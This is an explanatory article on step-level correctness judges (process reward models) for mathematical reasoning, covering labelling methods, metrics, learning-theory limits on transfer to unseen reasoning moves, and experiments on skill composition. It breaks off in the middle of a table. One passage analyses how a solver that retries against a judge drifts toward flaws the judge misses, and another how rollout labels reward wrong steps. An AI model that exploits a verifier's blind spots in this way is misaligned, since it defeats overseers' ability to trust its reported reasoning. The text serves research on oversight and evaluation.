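# Can step-by-step correctness judges assess kinds of reasoning they were not trained on?

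## Step judges and what counts as an unseen reasoning move

A step judge is a language model that reads a written solution, usually to a mathematics problem, and labels or scores each step for correctness. Research papers mostly call it a process reward model (PRM), and sometimes a step-level verifier. The solutions come from another language model, the solver, which writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. The older outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score, and developers normally train it on whether the final answer is correct. Solvers regularly reach correct answers through wrong steps, and checking only the answer misses these errors.

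Step judges learn from labelled steps. The best-known collections come from school and competition mathematics, where much of the work is routine, such as rearranging an equation, doing arithmetic or plugging in a value. Harder mathematics also needs other kinds of step. A solver may introduce a lemma (a helper claim that it proves or cites), split a problem into cases, try an inventive substitution, or notice its own error and go back. Each of these kinds of step is a "move", and a move is unseen for a given judge if the judge's step-labelled training data contains no example of it. Whether a judge trained on simple derivations can assess unseen moves is an open empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on how "unseen" is defined.

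### Inputs, outputs and uses

The judge takes in the problem and the solution so far, cut into steps, often at line breaks. A scoring judge returns a number for each step and no explanation. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the standard form as

$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t}))$$

where $x$ is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ the first $t$ steps, $f_\theta$ the network with its adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-[y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)]$, where the label $y_t$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. Confident mistakes cost the most: a score of 0.99 on a wrong step costs about 4.6, a score of 0.6 about 0.9. Nothing in this loss refers to rules of inference. The judge picks up whatever features of the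 text separate good steps from bad ones in its training set, which is why its behaviour on other kinds of step is in doubt at all.

A reasoning judge writes an analysis before its verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025) presents one model that does this and one that doesn't. The first writes a rationale before each verdict, while the second outputs only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and then a yes or no for the whole solution. Some reasoning judges are specially trained, and others are general-purpose models prompted to find the mistake.

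Either kind of judge can pass a wrong step (a false acceptance) or mark a correct step as wrong (a false rejection). A judge is sound if it never passes a wrong step and complete if it never rejects a correct one.

People use step judges for two things. One is best-of-N selection, in which the solver writes N solutions, the judge scores every step, a rule combines each solution's step scores into one number, and the solution with the highest number is chosen. The choice of rule matters because multiplying the scores penalises long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60 when multiplied, but 0.95 if the rule takes the lowest score.

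The other use is training the solver by reinforcement learning, with the judge's score after each step as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that step rewards give denser feedback than a reward for the final answer, but are harder to collect and easier to exploit when badly specified. Errors on unseen moves should do more harm here. A false acceptance during selection does damage only if a solution with that flaw turns up and ranks first, whereas during training it rewards the solver for producing the flaw again. A judge that rejects every unfamiliar move will also train the solver to avoid such moves.

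### Two sources of labels

Later work relies on step labels that are either collected from people or estimated automatically. Uesato and colleagues had already used human step labels on grade-school problems in 2022. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more of them, on harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The solutions came from a solver the team built on GPT-4. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. To use the labellers' time efficiently, the team mostly showed them solutions that the current judge had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

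In the main phase of data collection, labellers stopped at the first negative step in a solution, so the data contains almost nothing about what a solver does after an error, including catching it. To avoid a negative label, a step had to be not only correct but also reasonable, appropriate in context, and limited to computations that a reader could easily verify. An inventive substitution can look unreasonable until it proves useful a few lines later.

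The Math-Shepherd project replaced the people with sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To label a step, they hand the solution up to that point to another model, the completer, which writes N independent continuations. A program compares each continuation's final answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$:

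$$y^{\text{hard}} = 1 \text{ if any } a_j = a^*, \text{ else } 0 \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\#\{j : a_j = a^*\}}{N}$$

These are called rollout labels, after the usual word for a sampled continuation. Wang and colleagues sampled eight continuations per step and trained on the hard version of the labels, using about 170,000 solutions to grade-school word problems (the GSM8K dataset) and 270,000 to MATH problems. They used the resulting judge for both selection and solver training, whereas Lightman and colleagues had studied only selection.

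Rollout labels are easy to produce, but as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they estimate the chance of future success, not whether a step is correct. A strong model can reach the right answer after a wrong step, and a weak one can fail after a correct step. How often this happens depends on the material. When Wang and colleagues labelled 160 grade-school steps by hand, hard labels from four continuations agreed with theirs 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more continuations, apparently because the extra attempts caused more wrong steps to be labelled correct. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard rollout labels with the human labels in PRM800K and found 61% to 67% agreement, depending on which of seven models wrote the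 continuations.

The method has stayed in use anyway. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) counts a partial solution as correct if any continuation succeeds, and uses binary search to find the first error faster. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, still presents the soft version as a way to score a step. Zhang and colleagues also kept the method, but they discarded every solution where a second model, asked to find the error directly, located the error at a different step, which left about 40% of their data.

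Human labels are more trustworthy, but they become scarce as the mathematics gets harder. Transfer therefore matters for oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. For *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to mark the first error in 3,400 solutions. The annotators hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, so the team gave them reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the material because annotators couldn't agree. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed over 500 hours to label 1,860 steps of olympiad-level work, about sixteen minutes per step. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) notes that people can no longer supply reliable supervision for work beyond human ability. If judges trained on steps people can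 label also work on steps they can't, the easier labels could help supervise harder work. The checker need not always be the stronger model. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a same-sized model from a different family spotted wrong answers on a multiple-choice knowledge test as well as a much stronger model did, though the stronger checker did better on open-ended factual questions. That result is about answers and may not hold for steps.

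### A worked example

Take the problem of finding the real roots of

$$x^4 - 4x^3 + 5x^2 - 4x + 1 = 0.$$

The coefficients read the same forwards and backwards, which suggests a trick.

1. Divide by $x^2$ and group the terms: $\left(x^2 + \frac{1}{x^2}\right) - 4\left(x + \frac{1}{x}\right) + 5 = 0$.
2. Set $y = x + \frac{1}{x}$. Since $y^2 = x^2 + 2 + \frac{1}{x^2}$, the equation becomes $y^2 - 4y + 3 = 0$.
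3. Factor: $(y-1)(y-3) = 0$, so $y = 1$ or $y = 3$.
4. Lemma: for real nonzero $x$, $\left|x + \frac{1}{x}\right| \ge 2$. This rules out $y = 1$.
5. With $y = 3$, $x^2 - 3x + 1 = 0$, so $x = \frac{3 \pm \sqrt{5}}{2}$.

Someone who can check algebra can check most of these lines, but each less routine move also requires a check that isn't algebra. Dividing by $x^2$ and the substitution after it are valid only if $x$ is not zero. That holds here, because $x = 0$ turns the original equation into $1 = 0$, but the solution never mentions it, so a checker has to know to check for it. The case split in step 3 has to be exhaustive, and it is, because a product of two numbers is zero only when at least one of them is zero.

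Whether the lemma is true and whether it applies are separate questions. It is true because $(|x|-1)^2 \ge 0$ gives $|x| + \frac{1}{|x|} \ge 2$, and $x$ and $\frac{1}{x}$ have the same sign, so $\left|x + \frac{1}{x}\right| = |x| + \frac{1}{|x|}$. It applies because the problem asks for real roots. If the problem asked for all complex roots, the lemma would still be true of real $x$, but using it at the same step would be an error, because $y = 1$ would give two more roots, $\frac{1 \pm i\sqrt{3}}{2}$.

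If we delete step 4 and change step 3 to "$(y-1)(y-3) = 0$, so $y = 3$," the deduction becomes invalid because it drops the case $y = 1$ without justification. Zheng and colleagues tell their ProcessBench annotators to count a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects a solution's validity. But the final answer is still right, and most of eight continuations sampled from the altered step will solve $x^2 - 3x + 1 = 0$, so a rollout label would probably pass the step. In the cases that Xie and colleagues describe, a wrong step gets a good label because a later step repairs it. Here later steps can reach the right answer without repairing anything, because $y = 3$ is true for every real root of the quartic.

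The rollout label also depends on the particular numbers in the problem. Suppose the same omission occurs in $x^4 - 7x^3 + 14x^2 - 7x + 1 = 0$, where the substitution gives $(y-3)(y-4) = 0$. Both cases now produce real roots, and dropping $y = 3$ loses two of the four. Continuations will mostly end in a wrong answer, so the label will probably be negative. A judge trained on such labels is therefore trained on opposite labels for the same flaw.

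Real solutions contain the same flaw. Pandit and colleagues describe an olympiad proof in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases but handled only one of them. Their annotators marked the step as incomplete, but an open ByteDance model acting as judge accepted it. Right answers with faulty reasoning are not rare on hard problems. Among the right-answer solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected, the share with at least one wrong step ranged from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest olympiad set.

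### Three kinds of novelty

"Unseen" can mean several things, and the quartic helps to separate them. In the mildest sense, a familiar move is applied to new content. Suppose the judge's training labels include case splits in algebra, and the test includes a case split in number theory, on whether an integer is odd or even. The judge must still check that the cases cover everything.

An unseen move can also be a new combination of familiar ones. The labeled solutions might include substitutions, case splits and lemmas, but never all three in one argument. Checking each move separately is then not enough to check the quartic. The lemma is about $x$ and the cases are about $y$, so the judge has to use the substitution to work out what $x$ being real implies about $y$, and so why the first case is ruled out.

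A new kind of move is the hardest to judge. If every training label concerns rearrangement or arithmetic, the judge has never had a label for the flaw "a case is missing". The damaged quartic has that flaw but contains no bad algebra for the judge to find. Substituting $y = 3$ into $y^2 - 4y + 3$ gives zero, as it should.

The nearest published parallel seems to be *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark that draws on Boden's typology of creativity to separate exploratory, compositional and transformative generalization. Its compositional problems require a solver to combine strategies it learned separately, such as finding greatest common divisors and finding the roots of polynomials. Its transformative problems require a change of approach, such as replacing the enumeration of cases with a trick that works backwards. But OMEGA tests solvers, and its results don't necessarily apply to judges, because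 recognising that a trick works may be much easier than coming up with it.

These categories also depend on how finely one sorts moves. The proof of the lemma above is a short piece of algebra. If it is classed as "rearrangement", the whole quartic example is a new combination of old moves, but if "stating and using a lemma" is a separate category, the example is new in kind. A study that reports success on new reasoning therefore has to state how it sorted moves.

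### The pretraining problem

Even with the sorting fixed, "unseen" is hard to establish. A step judge is built from a base model already trained on an enormous amount of text, which is full of case splits, lemmas and corrections. Before training on the step labels in PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues tuned their base models on about 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical material, including problems with solutions and general discussion of mathematics. For the large models, this material also included roughly 500 million tokens that they list as critique-grading data, so their best judge had been trained on something close to judging before it was given any PRM800K labels. They also tried to remove the test problems from this material by matching strings, but say they can't guarantee that they caught them all, since people post reworded versions online. Removing every instance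 of a type of reasoning would be far harder than removing known problems.

In practice, a researcher can usually show only that a move is absent from the step labels. The cleanest feasible test would be to delete one kind of move from those labels, train a judge on the rest, test it on the deleted move, and compare it with a second judge trained on the same amount of data with the move left in. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Running it on PRM800K or Math-Shepherd would first require labeling the steps by kind of move, because the existing labels record only whether a step is good.

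The comparison should also include the base model, prompted but not trained on step labels. If that model already catches missing cases, a trained judge's success at catching them is little evidence of what it learned from its labels. Failure is easier to interpret, because if a trained judge misses the flaw, pretraining and labels together were not enough. The source of the skill hardly matters to someone who only wants a working judge, as long as people have written about the moves it has to assess. It matters when a stronger system produces a move that appears in no text, because pretraining can't have covered it.

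### Metrics

Studies of step judges report a handful of measures, and some of them reward quite different things. ProcessBench asks a judge to name the first wrong step in a solution or to declare the solution clean. If $a$ is the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must find the exact step, and $b$ its accuracy on fully correct ones, then ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

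The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A judge that passes everything has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so its harmonic mean is zero. Balanced accuracy is the simple average, $(a+b)/2$, which is 50% for the same judge. With $a = 20\%$ and $b = 95\%$, balanced accuracy is 57.5% and the harmonic mean is 33%. Pandit and colleagues report both measures, for single steps and for whole solutions. They call the harmonic mean "Balanced F1" because standard F1 uses precision (the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly) in place of one of the two accuracies.

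Both measures require a yes-or-no verdict, so a judge that outputs only a score needs a cut-off. Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the grade-school subset and kept it for the olympiad problems. A judge might rank unfamiliar steps well and still do badly because all its scores have shifted up or down. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem because it uses no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, and it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

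Another measure is best-of-N, the share of problems for which the judge's chosen solution has the right final answer. It is the easiest to compute because it needs no step labels, but it gives the weakest evidence about how well a judge assesses steps. The quartic solution with the missing case, for example, would count as a success. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge trained on their rollout labels did better at best-of-8 than one trained on PRM800K but was clearly worse at locating errors. They also found that several public judges gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, so these judges were to a fair extent grading answers.

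## What learning theory guarantees, and where the guarantees stop

Learning theory gives formulas for how many labelled solutions a judge must train on before its error on new solutions is reliably low. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) derives such formulas for judges that check reasoning step by step. The results are mostly discouraging for kinds of reasoning the judge was not trained on. The weaker guarantees hold only if test solutions come from the same source as the training solutions, and the stronger ones need assumptions that mathematics written in ordinary language rarely meets.

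### The framework

In this model, a judge is a function $h$ that takes a problem $x_0$ and a partial solution $(x_1, \dots, x_t)$. It returns YES if $x_t$ is a legitimate inference from everything before it, and NO otherwise. To check a whole solution, one runs $h$ on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. The first NO marks the first faulty step, and outputs after a faulty step don't count. The learner picks $h$ from a set $H$ of candidate judges, and the main theorems assume that one candidate makes no mistakes.

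Balcan and colleagues analyse three goals. Two of them, which they call trustable verification, rely on a gold-standard reasoner, a trusted source of correct proofs.

| Goal | Training data | What the judge must do | Data needed grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple verification | Random solutions, each labelled with its first wrong step, if any | Give the right verdict on most solutions from the same source | the logarithm of the number of candidates |
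| Trustable verification, few correct proofs | Random problems, each with all its gold-standard proofs | On most problems, accept every gold-standard proof and reject everything else | the logarithm of the number of candidates |
| Trustable verification, many correct proofs | Random problems, each with one random correct proof | Never accept a wrong proof, and on most problems accept most correct ones | the number of candidates itself |

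### Simple verification

For the simplest goal, Theorem 3.2 gives a sufficient number of labelled solutions:

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With this many labelled solutions, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that every candidate that fits all the training labels has error at most $\varepsilon$. A candidate with error above $\varepsilon$ judges a random solution correctly with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it fits all $m$ labels with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such candidates, so the probability that any of them fits all the labels is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which equals $\delta$ at the stated $m$.

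For $2^{20}$ candidates (about a million), an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.01, the formula gives $(13.86 + 4.61)/0.05$, or about 370 labelled solutions. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 14 more.

Real judges are chosen from far larger sets of candidates. A network with 7 billion weights stored in 16 bits each has $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, for which the formula gives over 1.5 trillion training solutions. PRM800K has 75,000. So the theorem doesn't explain why trained judges work as well as they do, and is more useful for showing which conditions a guarantee depends on.

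One condition is that the labels are right. Balcan and colleagues also treat the case where no candidate judge fits every label. The amount of data needed then grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the guarantee is only that the learned judge does nearly as well as the best candidate, as measured by the labels. If rollout labels mark the quartic solution with the missing case as correct, a judge can meet this standard by accepting that solution too.

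The other condition, which unseen moves break, is that new solutions come from the same distribution as the training solutions. Suppose one training solution in a thousand contains a case split. Misjudging every such solution adds only 0.1 percentage points to a judge's error, so the judge can still meet the 5% target. A random sample of 370 solutions contains no case split about 69% of the time. On harder problems, where 40% of solutions contain a case split, the same judge's error is at least 40%. It can reach 43% if mistakes on other solutions had already brought its original error up to 5%.

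More data helps with rare moves. To guarantee an error below 5% on the case-split solutions alone, the overall error has to be below $0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.00005$, which takes about 370,000 labelled solutions instead of 370. For a move that never occurs in the training distribution, no sample size gives such a guarantee.

### The distribution-shift bound

A standard way to quantify the damage comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. In the notation that Tian (2024) uses in *Lecture 2*, their first bound is essentially

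$$\text{err}_{\text{test}}(h) \le \text{err}_{\text{train}}(h) + d_{TV} + \mathbb{E}\,|f_{\text{train}} - f_{\text{test}}|$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{train}}$ is the error on the whole training distribution, beyond the sample itself. The last term is the average disagreement between the two labelling rules. It is zero if both datasets use the same standard of correctness. The middle term is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any set of inputs:

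$$d_{TV} = \sup_A |P_{\text{train}}(A) - P_{\text{test}}(A)|$$

In the case-split example, if everything else stays in proportion, the distance is $0.400 - 0.001 = 0.399$. The bound is then about 45%, close to the true worst case of 43%. But suppose every test step is of a kind absent from training. The set $A$ of all such steps has probability 0 in training and 1 in the test, so $d_{TV} = 1$. The bound is then at least 100%, so it gives no information in the case where one would want it.

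Ben-David and colleagues object that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and that it counts every difference between the distributions, even those that wouldn't affect any candidate judge's output. If the training solutions always call the unknown $x$ and the test solutions always call it $w$, the distance is 1, even though the mathematics is the same.

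They therefore replace it with a measure that counts only disagreements between candidates:

$$\sup_{h,h' \in H} \left|P_{\text{train}}(h \ne h') - P_{\text{test}}(h \ne h')\right|$$

If all candidates ignore the names of variables, renaming $x$ does not increase the measure. An unseen kind of move can increase it, because a rich set of candidates will include two that agree on every algebra step and disagree on every case split. If the training data contains only algebra steps and the test consists of case splits, the measure is 1 again.

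The improved bound also adds $\lambda$, the combined error of the best single candidate on both distributions. If $\lambda$ is large, no candidate does well on both, so training on the first can't produce one. Estimating $\lambda$ usually takes some labelled examples from the test distribution (*A survey on domain adaptation theory*, 2020), and for unseen moves we don't have those labels.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes an impossibility result for test inputs outside the region that training covers. Two problems can produce identical training data but require different answers in the new region, so no learner that sees only the training data can guarantee low error on both. A sharper bound wouldn't remove this limit. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes the related point that, outside the training region, any conditional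 probabilities for the labels are consistent with the training distribution.

The deletion experiment would create this situation by removing one kind of move from the step labels. The theory therefore rules out a guarantee based on those labels alone, but it doesn't predict that the judge would fail. Logic determines whether a case split is valid, just as it does for the steps the judge was trained on. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) similarly argues that bounds based on distance are often too pessimistic, because learning can carry over easily between two distributions that share some deeper structure, even when their inputs don't overlap at all. A pretrained model may well have learned such a structure, but a guarantee would require stating what the structure is and showing that the judge uses it.

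### VeriBound

In *VeriBound*, Rahman and Alsharari (2026) try to supply a guarantee for judges trained on step labels from formal checkers, and to explain the improvements on other kinds of reasoning reported in FoVer, an earlier project of this type. Their main theorem bounds the test error by the sum of the training error, the checker's labelling error, the total variation distance between training and test steps, a multiple of that distance, and terms for the complexity of the set of judges. No term is negative, and the distance is 1 when training and test steps don't overlap, so the bound then exceeds 100%.

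VeriBound also has errors that make it unsafe to rely on. It reports bounds of 0.235 and 0.252 for distances of 0.25 and 0.30, which is impossible because the distance is one of the terms added to get the bound. Its theorem on training speed says the loss approaches its global minimum but assumes only smoothness and limited noise. Without a further condition such as convexity, gradient descent can settle on a poor solution. Its definition of best-of-N picks the solution with the highest total, even though the judge outputs the probability that a step is *incorrect*. VeriBound doesn't explain FoVer's transfer, though that transfer may be real.

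### When the solver reacts to the judge

Distribution shift can have outside causes, such as harder problems, but Balcan and colleagues point out that the judge can cause it too. When the judge rejects a solver's fourth step, the solver will naturally replace that step and keep trying until something passes. The revised solutions no longer come from the judge's training distribution.

Repeated attempts alone can get a wrong step past a judge. Suppose a judge accepts 2% of wrong steps, and a solver that can't find a correct step submits 50 different wrong ones. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. In practice the errors probably cluster on whatever the judge handles badly. If it catches wrong algebra but misses incomplete case splits, a solver that keeps trying will end up with incomplete case splits.

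Trustable verification requires the judge to be right about *every* possible solution, however strange, to most problems from the same source as its training problems. This guarantee holds however much the solver adapts.

When each problem has only a few correct proofs, the sample size formula is the same as before, except that it gives the number of problems. With a million candidates and the same error rates, 370 problems are enough. The learner gets all the gold-standard proofs for each problem and arranges them in a tree that branches wherever two proofs diverge. At every point in the tree, it creates a negative example from each possible step that leaves the tree. A judge that fits all of these examples rejects every first wrong step on those problems, so it accepts no wrong solution to them.

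This result requires three assumptions, and each limits what it means for unseen moves. The problems must keep coming from the same distribution, so a guarantee for school problems doesn't extend to olympiad problems. The set of possible steps must be finite, because the learner has to list the wrong ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{250}$ possible steps of 50 tokens each, too many to list. The learner must also label every possible step at every point in the tree, so the result doesn't cover moves that are missing from the labels.

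The remaining assumption is that the gold-standard proofs define correctness. Suppose the only gold-standard proof for the quartic uses the substitution $y = x + \frac{1}{x}$. A solver could instead validly factor the polynomial as $(x^2 - x + 1)(x^2 - 3x + 1)$, but a judge that meets the standard would have to reject that solution. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also show that the standard is demanding when each problem has just one accepted proof, because such a judge can be turned into a solver by trying every possible step until the judge accepts one, then doing the same for the next step.

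### The price of never accepting a wrong step

Most interesting problems have many correct proofs, and nobody can list them all. In the third setting, the learner gets one random correct proof per problem and no wrong ones. It keeps every candidate that accepts all the proofs seen so far, and it accepts a new solution only if all the remaining candidates accept it. Since the perfect candidate always remains, the judge never accepts a wrong solution.

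This guarantee takes far more data than simple verification, for which 370 labelled solutions were enough. With the same million candidates and 1% failure probability, the bound in the paper's proof shows that about 145 million proofs are enough for a judge to accept at least 90% of correct proofs on 95% of problems. Balcan and colleagues prove that growth in proportion to $|H|$ is unavoidable in general. Their hard case divides all possible solutions into $|H|$ groups and makes exactly one group wrong. A group that hasn't appeared among the correct proofs may be the wrong one, or may not have come up yet. A judge that has seen only a quarter of the groups, but must accept at least half of all correct solutions, has to accept some groups it has never seen, and at least a third of the time the wrong group is among them.

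Some sets of candidate judges are much easier to learn. Suppose there are $n$ possible axioms, each either always legitimate or never legitimate, and each candidate judge accepts a different subset of them. There are $2^n$ candidates, but the data requirement grows only with $n$. The learner accepts all the axioms it has seen in a correct proof, and no others. It therefore accepts familiar axioms in new orders and combinations without more data, but rejects every new axiom, including the legitimate ones. Real reasoning steps are harder to judge than these axioms because their validity depends on context, as with the quartic's lemma, which holds only for real $x$.

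*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Solutions can arrive in any order, even one an adversary picks. The judge is told the right answer after each verdict, and the theory concerns how many mistakes the judge makes.

If both kinds of error are allowed, a majority vote among the remaining candidates makes at most $\log_2|H|$ mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. For 1,048,576 candidates, that is 20 mistakes. A judge that must stay sound has to reject whenever even one remaining candidate rejects, so a false rejection may eliminate only that candidate. For some sets $H$ of the same size, an adversary can force $|H| - 1$ = 1,048,575 mistakes, all of them false rejections.

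In the set that forces this, each candidate rejects one particular solution and accepts all the others. If the judge may make one false acceptance, the total number of mistakes drops from $|H| - 1$ to 1, because the judge can accept everything until it is wrong once, and that mistake identifies the bad solution. The 2026 paper's general bound also shows a large saving for other finite sets. With a million candidates, a judge can limit its mistakes to 1,447 if it may make one false acceptance, and to 184 if it may make two. Some infinite sets require more false acceptances. In one geometric example with $d$ dimensions, mistakes have no finite limit unless the judge may make at least $d-1$ of them by false acceptance.

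The paper also shows that if steps fall into separate groups, and the rule for judging each group is independent of the others, the worst-case number of mistakes overall is the sum of the worst-case numbers for the groups. This holds both for a judge that may make either error and for one that must stay sound. One example is travel plans, where checking a hotel booking and checking an activity need different criteria. If rearrangements and case splits were independent in this sense, learning to judge rearrangements perfectly would not reduce the worst-case number of mistakes on case splits. A judge can transfer between them only if its criteria for the two have something in common.

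*Verify to Amplify* also shows how a learned judge can improve a weak solver. If a solver gets each next step right with probability 0.3, it completes a ten-step solution about six times in a million. With a reliable judge, it can try each step repeatedly and keep the first attempt the judge accepts. For a 1% failure probability, 24 tries per step are enough. If the judge rejects all of them, the system outputs "I don't know". The system gives a wrong solution only if the judge accepts a wrong step, and when the judge rejects correct steps, the system mostly abstains.

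Rejecting correct steps can also do indirect harm, because a solver may change its behaviour after a rejection. Balcan and colleagues construct a solver that, once the judge has rejected a correct step, starts proposing a particular wrong step that its ordinary output almost never contains. A judge trained only on sessions supervised by a perfect judge gets no examples of this change. Unless it rejects a fixed share of correct steps, its false-acceptance rate can exceed that of a judge trained on its own sessions by a factor that grows with the complexity of $H$. The remedy is to label what the solver does under the current judge, somewhat as Lightman and colleagues did for PRM800K. But this adds new moves to the training data as they appear, so the judge is no longer assessing moves it was not trained on.

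Without those labels, a judge that must never accept a wrong unfamiliar step may have to reject many correct ones. A formal checker avoids this problem because its rules are fixed, not inferred from examples. For a learned judge, the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a solver uses 1,000 unfamiliar kinds of move, of which exactly one is always wrong and the rest are always right. If a false acceptance carries a loss of $c_a$ and a false rejection a loss of $c_r$, the 2026 analysis gives a best achievable worst-case loss of $\min(c_a, 999\,c_r)$. Rejecting every unfamiliar move until someone has labelled it is therefore the better policy only if one false acceptance does more harm than 999 false rejections. That might hold for a proof that other people will build on, or in best-of-N selection, where a false rejection does little harm as long as another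 correct solution is available.

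## Experiments on recombining skills and acquiring new ones

Theory can't guarantee that a model will handle steps unlike those in its training data, but experiments can measure whether it does. Several groups have controlled which skills a model learns, then tested it on new combinations of those skills or on skills left out of its training. All of them tested solvers, so their results are only indirect evidence about judges. A judge might succeed where a solver fails, because checking a step can be easier than finding it. A solver's success also doesn't show that a judge would succeed, since in at least one training experiment, practice at solving problems did not make a model a better judge.

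### Deduction rules missing from the prompt

Saparov and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples*. They put a few worked proofs in a model's prompt, then posed a problem whose proof was longer than the examples, combined more rules, or needed a rule that no example used. A program generated the problems from invented facts. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) lists the six rules used in the test: modus ponens (from "A" and "if A then B", infer "B"), joining two statements with "and", separating them again, weakening "A" to "A or B", proof by cases, and proof by contradiction.

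The four models in the study could combine rules into more complex proofs than the examples showed, but they had trouble with longer proofs. They also needed an explicit example before they could produce a proof by cases or by contradiction. Both rules start from a temporary assumption, and the model has to track which lines depend on it. The other four rules work directly on established lines.

This result is now dated, and the rules were missing only from the prompt, not from the models' training text. No one appears to have repeated the test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer evidence is *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), which tested 24 models released since late 2024 on writing and checking proofs in natural deduction, a formal system whose standard rules include proof by cases and proof by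 contradiction. On one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. On a harder one, OpenAI's o3 scored 22%. Stronger models can evidently write such proofs, but their prompts explained the proof language, so the study didn't test how models handle missing rules.

Smaller models still have more trouble with proof by contradiction. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned small models on syllogism data that left out the shortest or the longest inferences. Accuracy dropped on the missing lengths, more clearly for proof by contradiction than for choosing premises. Length can be an obstacle even when the rules are simple. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) reports failures on single straight chains of inferences more than ten steps long.

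### New combinations of practised skills

In *OMEGA*, templates generate the problems, so the researchers know which strategy each problem requires. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems per setting. The mildest test, which they call exploratory, uses harder problems from a family the model was trained on. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the training difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points.

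For the compositional test, the model practised two skills separately and then had to use both in one problem. Practice greatly improved some single skills, with accuracy on polygon-rotation problems rising by nearly 70 points from 13%. But practising both skills separately usually helped much less with the combined problems. On most of them the gain was about 6 points or less, and for greatest common divisors combined with polynomial roots it was zero. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a related one made the gain much smaller.

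He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, look more closely at why, using tasks that involve operations on data structures, such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Models that practised whole sequences of operations improved at both sequences and single operations. Models that practised only single operations improved at those but gained little on sequences, especially when insertions and deletions alternated. The gap was widest on a task where the model has to split a list, process the parts separately and merge the results. Models that had practised only the individual operations performed them almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the whole task fell to nearly zero as the lists grew.

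He and colleagues also prove a bound on how often a solver fails at a task of $T$ steps:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_T = \sup_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the solver's error rate on single operations, and $c$ is a situation it may face, defined by the operations available next and their inputs. The share of training situations of type $c$ is $q(c)$, and $\mu_t(c)$ is the probability of meeting $c$ at step $t$ if there have been no mistakes so far. When training matches the full task perfectly, $C_T$ takes its lowest value, $T$. With ten steps and a 1% error rate, the failure rate is then at most 10%. But if a situation comes up once in every task and makes up only one in 1,000 training situations, $C_T$ is at least 1,000 and the bound is useless. Tasks with branches can also create situations that never occur when operations are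 practised singly, and then even perfect accuracy on single operations doesn't guarantee any success on the full task.

Transfer works better when training includes some combinations. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, link two problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first, for example "Y is 6 less than X". They trained models on linked pairs and tested them on chains of three:

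| Model size (billions of parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
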